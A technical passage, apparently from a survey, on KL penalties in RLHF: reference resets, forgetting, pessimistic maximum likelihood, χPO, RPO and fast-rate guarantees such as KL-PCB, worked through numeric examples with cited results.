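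According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the argument for removing the penalty was that a large divergence does no harm if it supports better reasoning. That argument is much stronger when a program checks answers against a known solution than when the reward is learned from preferences. The program is as reliable on unusual responses as on common ones, while a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. In the running example, if a program correctly scored C at 0, lowering β would move probability to B and the true reward would approach 2. With the reward model that scores C at 3, lowering β moves probability to C, whose true reward is 0.

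DAPO's success is thus evidence that the penalty is unnecessary for getting correct answers when the reward is reliable, but not that RLHF can do without it. Even a reward that checks answers perfectly may omit other things that matter, such as whether people can follow the reasoning.

### Resetting the reference policy

Other developers keep the penalty but move the reference policy. In a long training run, the divergence from a fixed reference can grow until the penalty outweighs the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training on problems with checkable answers then stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy and restarts the optimizer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using such a reset in one run after scores on programming-contest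 problems suddenly fell, and in others after progress stopped and the KL spiked despite the penalty.

After the reference policy is reset to the current policy, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model. If √KL adds up from one phase to the next, as Gao and colleagues assume in their analysis of repeated RLHF, five phases that each move the policy 4 nats from its latest reference leave it 100 nats from the original model.

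In theory, resets achieve the same thing as a weaker penalty. If the first phase reaches its optimum π₁ and the reward stays the same, the second phase gives

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

This is the optimal policy for half the original β. In general, k phases at β give the same policy as one phase at β/k.

Real training does not follow this equivalence exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested resets with a learned reward, including on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarize. Resets worked better than using a smaller β from the start. They also beat keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in later phases, even though that schedule has the same optimum as resets at each phase. The paper attributes this to each reset holding the policy near a region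 where the reward model had proved accurate. Longer phases gave more gold reward for the same KL, which fits this explanation because the policy has more time to settle before each reset. These results suggest that the penalty can affect true quality through the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not include.

### Does a lower KL prevent forgetting?

The evidence on lost abilities comes mostly from comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning damaged the old skills, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The reinforcement learning runs stayed close to the original model without a KL penalty because they learned from the model's own answers, whereas the supervised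 runs copied answers from elsewhere.

A curve based on KL(π_ref‖π) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs and 96% in a small image-classification task. The usual penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which explained 93% in the image task. In a more direct test on the image task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

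Adding a KL penalty does not necessarily prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without a penalty of β = 0.05. The penalty made little difference to how well the models learned new skills or how much they lost on other tasks, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Where the training answers came from mattered much more. After training on general-knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and nothing with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold.

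*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) added a fairly strong KL penalty, β = 0.1, to supervised fine-tuning on new documents. The penalty's effect on mathematics scores differed greatly between settings.

| Model and documents | Before training | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, synthetic news | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
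| Qwen 2.5 3B, biomedical texts | 37.2 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, synthetic news | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 |

They also measured the correlation between KL on the new documents and forgetting for each combination of two models, two sets of documents and two skills. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each was computed from only six training runs, so it would need a magnitude above about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance. The results neither support nor refute the pattern in *RL's Razor* in this setting.

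The results are probably mixed partly because the penalty averages the divergence over the training prompts. A policy can stay close to the reference on medical questions but change how it answers mathematical ones, and the penalty can be the same as if the change were spread evenly over both.

### Variety under the penalty

A low KL does not guarantee variety either. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of only 0.94 nats from the reference policy, and the mathematics model in the ARMOR experiments seemed to keep losing solution methods even under a strong penalty.

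*The Choice of Divergence* addresses this loss of diversity in training on checkable answers by changing the divergence used in the penalty. One option is KL(π_ref‖π). Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two policies' KL divergences from their average. It penalizes both adding new responses and abandoning old ones, but it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For a policy that always answers B, it is only 0.28 nats, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for this collapse.

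## Guarantees on true reward and why the KL penalty falls short

A guarantee for an offline method limits how much worse the trained policy can be than some other policy. Here "worse" means a lower expected true reward, with no penalty subtracted. If π̂ is the trained policy and π_c is a comparison policy that we would like to match, the loss is

J(π_c) − J(π̂)

A KL penalty may be part of the training method, but it does not count in the result.

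Huang and colleagues conclude that much overoptimization is avoidable because current methods waste information in the data. No method can reliably find a good response if the data contain no evidence about it, but a pessimistic method can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. The researchers also prove that the KL penalty does not provide enough pessimism to achieve this.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

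Zhu and colleagues worked out how to be pessimistic under their assumption of a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with d known features φ and d unknown weights θ. Their method starts from the usual maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and then asks which other weights the data leave plausible. The answer depends on how the compared responses differed:

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ, where u_i = φ(x_i, y_i) − φ(x_i, y_i′)

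for n comparisons between responses y_i and y_i′. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the confidence set

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ c √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

where c is a constant and γ is a number that shrinks as the possible range of rewards grows. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions where many compared pairs differed and wide in the others. If no pair differed in some direction, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ keeps the set bounded.

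The method then scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set would give it. For a linear reward this has a simple form:

low estimate = fitted value − (radius of the set) × (coverage term)

The coverage term is √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u), where u is the policy's average feature vector minus a baseline vector v. The method needs a baseline because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first weight, so without a baseline the coverage term for either response would be very large. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes the problem and does not change which policy is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

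We can try a rough version on the running example. Suppose that C won its only two comparisons, one against A and one against B, by luck, and that the fitted scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. Relative to A, B scores 1 with a standard error of about 0.33, and C scores 3 with a standard error of about 2.6. If we subtract two standard errors from each, the low estimates relative to A are 0.3 for B and −2.2 for C. The pessimistic policy therefore always answers B and earns a true reward of 2, while a policy that maximizes the fitted reward always answers C and earns 0.

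The proof of the guarantee is short. Let Ĵ be the low estimate, and leave out the baseline, which shifts every policy equally. The loss is a sum of three differences:

[J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle difference is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last is also at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, because Ĵ is a policy's lowest value under any weights in the set. The loss is then at most the first difference, the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the value of π_c, which is at most twice the radius times the coverage term of π_c. This bound is of order √(d/n) times that coverage term, so single-policy coverage is enough. Without pessimism, the last difference would be the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates the chosen policy's value, and choosing the highest-scoring policy tends to make that amount large.

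Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses hard problems with d/3 prompts, each with two responses that nearly tie for best. One of the two rarely appears in the comparisons, so there is too little data to show which is better on each prompt, and any algorithm will often choose wrongly.

### Four responses on which the fitted reward fails

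Zhu and colleagues compare this method with a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Their example has one prompt and four responses, here called Q, S, T and U. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. A third feature is zero for all four responses and can be ignored.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
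| Q | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| S | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of Q with S and a single comparison of S with T. Q and S differ only in the second feature, so those n − 1 comparisons measure the second weight accurately. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the comparison of S with T.

S is worse than T by 1, but it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. Q then outscores U, and S outscores T, so the policy answers Q or S and loses at least 1 compared with always answering U. More comparisons of Q with S do not help because they provide no information about the first weight. The theorem's lower bound on the expected loss is 0.1 for any n, and this calculation gives about 0.27 for large n.

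The pessimistic policy does well here even though U, the best response, never appears in the data. U differs from T only in the second feature, and the data give a good estimate of that feature's weight. The low estimates for Q and S use the worst plausible value of the first weight, so the policy chooses T or U whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. It then loses at most 0.1, and this loss also disappears as n grows.

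The example includes only one comparison between S and T, however large n becomes. If the number of these comparisons grew in proportion to n, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward would eventually succeed too. The assumption is more realistic for language models than it looks, because some responses stay rare in a dataset of any size. However, the policy that fails maximizes the fitted reward without a KL penalty, so the example does not show that standard RLHF fails.

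### When a penalty acts as pessimism

Confidence sets are hard to use with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not shrink as the data grow, and they leave open how to remove it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers such methods impractical for language models, partly because after computing the set, one must still find the policy with the highest worst-case value over the rewards in it. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty in InstructGPT might serve as a practical substitute.

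Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. A pessimistic penalty must be at least as large as the amount by which the reward model might overrate a policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that amount to at most √(C^π × ε²), where C^π is the average probability ratio and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence is never more than the logarithm of C^π, so it can be modest even when C^π, and therefore the possible error, is very large.

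A penalty proportional to C^π does not have this problem, because for any β

√(C^π × ε²) ≤ β C^π + ε²/(4β)

The penalty β C^π covers the possible error except for ε²/(4β), which is the same for every policy. Huang and colleagues express this penalty through the χ² divergence (pronounced "chi-squared"):

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² = ½ (C^π − 1)

Penalizing χ² and penalizing C^π are thus the same apart from a constant and a rescaling of β.

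### The running example with C overrated at 4

Suppose again that the reward model is wrong only about C, but now scores it at 4. With the KL penalty at β = 0.5, the weights π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) are 4.4 for A, 21.3 for B and 29.8 for C, so C gets 54% of the probability.

With the penalty β C^π, setting the derivatives equal gives a linear formula instead of an exponential one:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × (r̂(y) − λ) / (2β)

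or zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.25, λ is 0.92, and C gets 0.01 × 3.08 / 0.5, or about 6%.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Reward model's score | True reward | KL (nats) | C^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 2.99 | 0.85 | 1.97 | 29 |
| KL | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.74 | 1.48 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| C^π | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 2.03 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 2.2 |

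With the KL penalty at β = 0.5, the reward model overrates the policy by 2.15. The penalty is only 0.5 × 1.97, or 0.99, so the penalized score is still far above the true reward. With the C^π penalty, the reward model overrates the policy by 0.25 and the penalty is 0.55. Subtracting the reference policy's own penalty of 0.25 leaves 0.30, which is still larger than the error.

In this example, the KL penalty works best with β at about 1.3. The policy then gives C only 7% of the probability, but the penalty also limits the shift from A to B, which would have been an improvement. The C^π penalty can restrain C while limiting B less, because it grows with the ratio π/π_ref rather than with its logarithm. It beats the best KL result at every β from 0.05 to 0.95 and reaches a true reward of 1.86 at its best.

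This example deliberately combines a very rare response with a very large error. If C deserved its score of 4, the comparison would reverse, with the KL policy at β = 0.5 earning 2.99 and the C^π policy at β = 0.25 only 2.03. Pessimism protects against rare responses with inflated scores, but it also misses rare responses that are good.

### χPO

The χ² penalty could simply replace the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF, but Huang and colleagues mainly study a version without a separate reward model. It modifies DPO, which treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of a response and fits the policy to the comparisons by minimizing the average of

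−log σ(β log(z_w) − β log(z_l)), where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the winning and losing responses. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm with

φ(z) = z + log z

and minimizes the average of −log σ(β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l)), after clipping the difference inside σ to lie between −2R_max and 2R_max. R_max is the largest possible reward, with rewards running from 0 to R_max.

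The new term z comes from the χ² penalty, and log z comes from a KL penalty with the same β. The KL penalty is needed because DPO relies on recovering the rewards from the best policy, which is not always possible with the χ² penalty alone. In the running example with the C^π penalty at β = 0.2, the best policy gives A a probability of exactly zero, and it would still do so if A's reward were lower. Adding the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, so each ratio again corresponds to one reward.

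The change mainly affects responses that become much more likely, since log z dominates for those that become less likely. Raising a response's ratio from 10 to 100 increases log z by 2.3 but φ(z) by 92.3, so under χPO such a policy implies a far larger reward difference. The best policy under the combined penalty gives each response at most about 1 + R_max/β times its reference probability, while the KL penalty alone permits ratios as high as about exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the example with C overrated at 4, the best policy under the combined penalty at β = 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.05 and has a true reward of 1.57. Under the KL penalty alone, these values are 0.54 and 0.85.

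The theorem for χPO uses three quantities. Let Π be the set of policies that the model can represent, let κ be the value of C^π for the comparison policy, and let

ε = V_max × e^(2R_max) × √(log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where V_max is the largest difference between two responses' implied rewards under any policy in Π. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ √κ × ε + β κ + ε²/β

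The term √κ × ε is the effect of reward errors on the comparison policy's responses. The term βκ is the bias from penalizing a good policy for moving away from the reference. The term ε²/β is the remaining overoptimization, which grows as β shrinks. Setting β = ε/√κ makes all three equal, so the loss is of order √(κ/n). As with pessimistic maximum likelihood, the only coverage in the bound is that of the comparison policy.

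The argument behind it starts from the trained policy's implied rewards. These are accurate on the reference policy's responses, because χPO fits them to comparisons of those responses, and the trained policy is the best policy for them under the combined penalty. The penalty therefore offsets the possible error on the trained policy's own responses, as in the inequality above, leaving only ε²/β. The theorem assumes that Π contains the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty.

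### The costs of the guarantee

The factor e^(2R_max) can make the bound very large. In the running example R_max is 2, so the factor is about 55, and the number of comparisons needed for a given loss is multiplied by its square, about 3,000. The factor reflects the difficulty of measuring large reward gaps from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A response better by 5 wins 99.3% of its comparisons and one better by 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes many comparisons to tell these gaps apart. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a similar exponential factor through γ.

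Choosing β is also difficult, because the best value depends on κ, which differs between comparison policies. Huang and colleagues prove that when the candidate policies come from a set of bounded reward functions, a single β works for all comparison policies. But they do not know how to find it from the data, because it depends on the policies' coverage and true reward. One can instead set β = ε, but the bound on the loss is then of order κ/√n instead of √(κ/n), which is 10 times as large when κ is 100.

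The dependence on V_max is easier to avoid. Huang and colleagues also analyze RLHF with a separate reward model and a smoothed penalty, which uses π/(π_ref + ηπ) in place of π/π_ref. This ratio never exceeds 1/η, so a few extreme responses cannot dominate the estimated penalty. The resulting guarantee does not involve V_max, but it requires additional prompts, which need no human labels.

### Why no β rescues DPO

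Huang and colleagues prove that choosing β well does not fully fix the weakness of the KL penalty. Their construction starts with one prompt and four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 |
| Filler | the rest | 0 |

The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of Good and Bad. A dataset of n pairs contains 2n responses, and for large n the chance that neither Good nor Bad is among them is about e^(−2), or 13%. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. It can't tell from such data which response is Good, but it should still be able to match a policy that always answers Safe, for which C^π is only 2.

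Under the wrong reward function, DPO assigns Safe a weight of ½ e^(1/(2β)) and Bad a weight of (1/(2n)) e^(1/β). The two weights are equal when β = 1/(2 ln n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000. At that β, the policy already outputs Bad almost half the time, and at a smaller β it outputs Bad more often.

A larger β reduces that risk but limits how much the policy improves elsewhere. The construction adds a second, equally common prompt on which Safe is slightly better than everything else, by ln 2/(2 ln n), or 0.05 for n = 1,000. At β = 0.072, DPO answers Safe on this prompt only two thirds of the time, and even less often at a larger β. For any β, the expected loss in the unlucky case is therefore at least a constant divided by log n. For β at or above the threshold, the bound is about 0.006 with a thousand comparisons and 0.003 with a million.

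χPO achieves a loss of order 1/√n on the same problem, which falls by a factor of about 32 between a thousand comparisons and a million. With β near 1/√n, or 0.03 for a thousand comparisons, Bad gets at most about 33 times its reference probability, which is under 2%. A small β is then safe, and with a small β the policy can also improve on the second prompt.

The construction is a worst case. It lets the rare responses become rarer as n grows, allows only two reward functions, and assumes the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. But it reproduces an effect researchers have seen in practice, where DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. When β is below the threshold and the learner picks the wrong reward function, DPO moves probability to Bad, which is not in the data, and every response in the data becomes less likely than under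 the reference policy.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that DPO's weakness instead comes from computing regularization only on stored responses, which is inappropriate once the policy has moved away from them. If so, the remedy is to reweight the stored data rather than change the divergence.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

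A simpler fix is to train the model to keep imitating good responses while it learns from comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. DPO's loss is lowest when the middle response has zero probability, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rest, so a policy that gives the best and worst responses half the time each also minimizes it. Adding −log π(best) to the loss leaves only one minimizer, the policy that always gives the best response.

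Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), minimizes

DPO loss + η β × average of −log π(y | x) over baseline responses

In the experiments, the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the dataset. For each pair, β changes only the size of DPO's update, which always raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The added term, weighted by η, changes the direction of the update, so that the winner's own probability tends to rise.

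The theory behind RPO starts from a game. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with the baseline, but has to pay for fitting the comparisons badly. The method outputs the policy that does best against this adversary:

max over π of min over r of { η [E_π r − E_base r − β KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }

where L(r) is the usual loss of the reward function on the comparisons. This is another form of pessimism, with a cost for implausible rewards instead of a hard boundary around the plausible ones. Liu and colleagues prove that its loss in true reward falls as 1/√n for any comparison policy that the data cover. The bound holds for general reward functions, although it also has an exponential factor in the range of rewards.

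RPO solves the problem in the opposite order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. That policy is given by the exponential formula, and substituting it turns the game into the loss above. The two orders give the same policy if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size can represent.

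The construction with Good and Bad shows why convexity matters. If the learner could average the two reward functions, Good and Bad would each score 1/2, the same as Safe, and the learner would have no reason to prefer either to Safe. With only the two original functions, a learner that chooses the reward first must favor either Good or Bad. The imitation term cannot correct a wrong choice, because the data contain only Safe and Filler, and the two candidate policies give those responses the same probabilities. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO with a supervised loss has the same 1/log n limit as DPO alone, even on problems where the original game succeeds.

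RPO can still help in practice, although this result rules out a general guarantee for it. Liu and colleagues applied it to two chat models in the Zephyr series and reported better results than DPO on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. They also found that the probability of preferred responses fell less with RPO.

### χPO on real summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's summaries beat those in the dataset. The figures are averages over three training runs.

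| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.05 and one pass, the standard setting for DPO, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. The difference grows when the penalty is weak or training is long, as expected from the theory that DPO overoptimizes under those conditions. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win after four passes, while χPO's still win about half the time.

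The best DPO result is almost as good as the best χPO result, so the experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, not that it produces better summaries. Some of that robustness is expected because, at the same β, χPO applies the χ² penalty in addition to the KL penalty. χPO does not entirely remove overoptimization, as its win rate at β = 0.05 falls to 48.0% after four passes.

The tested method also differs from the one in the theorem. The ratios π/π_ref sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues raised them to a power and gave the logarithm its own weight. They chose the exponent and the weight with a small search at each β, an advantage that DPO did not have.

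## Guarantees on the penalized objective and why they are faster

No method can guarantee that its loss in true reward falls faster than about 1/√n, because that is how quickly estimates of a reward improve with n comparisons. Several researchers have instead proved guarantees that keep the KL penalty in the score. If π* is the best policy for the true reward under the penalty, these guarantees limit

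J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂)

By the loss identity, this penalized loss equals β KL(π̂‖π*), so it is zero only when the trained policy π̂ matches π* on every response. The loss can fall as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε².

### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose that in the running example, with β = 1, the reward model overrates A slightly and scores B and C correctly.

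| A overrated by | Penalized loss |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0195 |
| 0.2 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 |

Each time the error halves, the loss falls to about a quarter. This happens because every response has the same penalized score under π*, so moving a little probability from B to A barely lowers the penalized objective. When the error is 0.1, the expected true reward falls by 0.0232, but the policy also moves closer to the reference policy, which reduces the penalty by 0.0220. The loss is the difference, about 0.0012.

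For small errors in general,

penalized loss ≈ (variance of the reward error under π*) / (2β)

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. This constant does not add to the loss, because an error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no variance. Reward estimates from n comparisons are typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the loss depends on the square of that amount, which gives the 1/n rate.

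Without the KL penalty, nothing offsets the lost reward. A policy that must pick one of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses either nothing or 0.1. With n comparisons, a learner cannot reliably tell apart rewards that differ by less than about 1/√n, so in the worst case it loses about that much reward.

The quadratic formula helps only while the reward errors are small compared with β. An error of size e causes a loss of about e²/β, which is more than e once e exceeds β. The ordinary linear bound is then better, and the penalty's advantage disappears.

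### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues already measured success by the penalized objective. Their offline method adds the KL penalty to the pessimistic maximum likelihood of Zhu and colleagues, and the bound on its loss has the same form. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough, but the method needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons for a linear reward with d features.

If the baseline feature vector is the reference policy's average feature vector, the reference policy's coverage term is zero. The trained policy then, with high probability, does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective, however poor the data are.

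The slow rate came from the proof, in which the reward errors entered linearly. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, replaced that step with a quadratic one. Write e(x, y) for the reward error, and consider the blended reward γ r̂ + (1 − γ) r*, which moves from the true reward at γ = 0 to the estimate at γ = 1. Let π_γ be the best policy for that blend under the penalty. They prove that for some γ between 0 and 1,

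J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) × E_{π_γ}[e²]

The γ that applies is unknown, so the data have to cover every policy on the path from π* to π̂. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore assume all-policy coverage, measured by the largest D² of any response, which is 100 in the running example. For a fixed dataset, their analysis requires about D²/(βε) observations, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward model.

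They also show that labeling responses from an intermediate policy can reduce the total number of labels needed. Their two-stage method first labels about D²/β² responses from the reference policy, which is enough to bring the reward error below β everywhere. It then trains the intermediate policy and labels about 1/(βε) of its responses. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage takes about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, whereas the offline bound is a million. For pairwise comparisons, both label counts also include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

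Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) removed the need for all-policy coverage in offline learning with a method called KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits (KL-PCB). Their paper, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, is a retitled version of the one that defined coverage through D². KL-PCB fits a reward model, subtracts an uncertainty margin from each response's score, and puts the lowered scores into the exponential formula for the best policy. Xiong and colleagues had already proposed a very similar procedure, so most of the improvement is in the analysis.

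The new proof uses the fact that, with high probability, a pessimistic estimate never exceeds the true reward. As the blend moves from the true reward toward the pessimistic estimate, the policy gives less probability to the responses that the estimate underrates most. Those responses have the largest squared errors, so the average squared error cannot increase. It is therefore largest at γ = 0, where the policy is π*, and the proof needs coverage only of π*.

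In the running example with β = 0.5, overrating C by 4 lowers the penalized objective by 1.76, because the policy then gives C more than half the time. Underrating C by 4 lowers it by only 0.0002, because π* hardly ever gives C. D² averages about 2.4 over the responses of π*, compared with its maximum of 100.

KL-PCB needs about D²_{π*}/(βε) observations, where D²_{π*} is that average. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor for the coverage of π*.

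The same paper finds that some stronger penalties remove the need for pessimism and coverage. With the χ² penalty, for example, a learner can use the plain reward estimate and still reach a rate of 1/(βε), because the penalty alone keeps the policy close enough to the data. The loss in this result includes the χ² penalty, so the guarantee differs from the one for χPO, which concerns true reward.

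### KL-PCB with a table of ratings

The method is easiest to follow when every response has its own unrelated reward and the data are noisy numeric ratings. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study this case in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Let there be S prompts and A possible responses to each, with true rewards between 0 and 1. (These letters are unrelated to the responses in the running example.) The algorithm has three steps:

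1. For each prompt and response, count the ratings N and compute their average.
2. Subtract √(4 log(2SA/δ) / N) from the average, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. A response with no ratings gets a score of −1.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(score/β).

To apply this to the running example, we halve the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1, and halve β from 1 to 0.5 to keep π* the same. Suppose the log has 10,000 ratings, of which 6,000 are for A, 3,900 for B and 100 for C. With δ = 0.05, the method subtracts 0.06 from A's average, 0.07 from B's and 0.44 from C's. If the averages equal the true rewards, the trained policy gives A 36.7% of the time, B 63.2% and C 0.1%. The best policy would give A 36.1% of the time, B 63.7% and C 0.2%. The penalized loss is about 0.0002.

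### How the error depends on β

Ji and colleagues worked out how the loss depends on β in this setting. Let C be the largest ratio between the probabilities that π* and π_ref give to any response, and write SAC for the product of S, A and C. Up to constants and logarithms, the loss of KL-PCB is

- SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) when β is below it

On a single prompt, a response with reference probability π_ref(y) receives about n × π_ref(y) ratings, so the squared error of its estimated reward is about 1/(n × π_ref(y)). Averaging this error over responses drawn from π* gives a sum of A terms π*(y)/(n × π_ref(y)), each at most C/n. When S prompts share the data, the bound becomes SAC/n. Dividing by β gives the fast rate, while bounding the loss by the average unsquared error gives the slow rate.

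For SAC = 1,000 and 100,000 ratings, SAC/n is 0.01 and the change occurs at β = 0.1.

| β | Loss with 100,000 ratings | Loss with 1,000,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Ten times as much data reduces the loss tenfold at β = 1, but only by a factor of about 3 at β = 0.01, as it would without a penalty. The table holds SAC fixed, although in a real problem C usually rises as β falls and π* moves further from the reference.

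Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for the fast rate holds only when β is below about 0.36, so the figures for β = 1 and β = 0.5 are sufficient but not shown to be necessary.

The usual rate for true reward, √(SC/n), lacks the factor A because C has a different meaning there when several responses are equally good. Suppose the reference policy gives 300 responses equal probability, and 100 of them tie for best. Without a penalty, one optimal policy always gives the same one of those 100, so C is 300 for that policy. With even a very small penalty, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all 100, so C is only 3. With S = 1 and A = 300, the usual rate is √(300/n) and the rate with the factor A is √(900/n), which are of the same order.

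These results apply to the tabular setting, where each prompt-response pair has its own reward, unrelated to the others. They would be useless for text if S and A had to count every possible prompt and response. Ji and colleagues leave open whether equally sharp results hold for reward models that generalize.

### Learning without pessimism

KL-PCB requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Wu and colleagues reach the 1/ε rate under both the Bradley–Terry model and general preferences by using the fitted model without adjustment, which they call greedy sampling. "Greedy" refers to this use of the estimate, and the resulting policy is still random.

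The argument again relies on the penalty keeping policies close to the reference policy. When rewards are between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy, and every policy on the path between π* and π̂, has probabilities within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. The average squared error under any of these policies is therefore at most e^(1/β) times the average under the reference policy, which we can measure directly from the data.

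The drawback of this bound is its factor of e^(1/β), which is only 2.7 at β = 1 but about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05. The theorem for the Bradley–Terry model has an even larger constant, e^(2/β + 1), which is about 6 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.05. KL-PCB's bound has no such factor, but it depends on C, which can be as large as e^(1/β) in the worst case.

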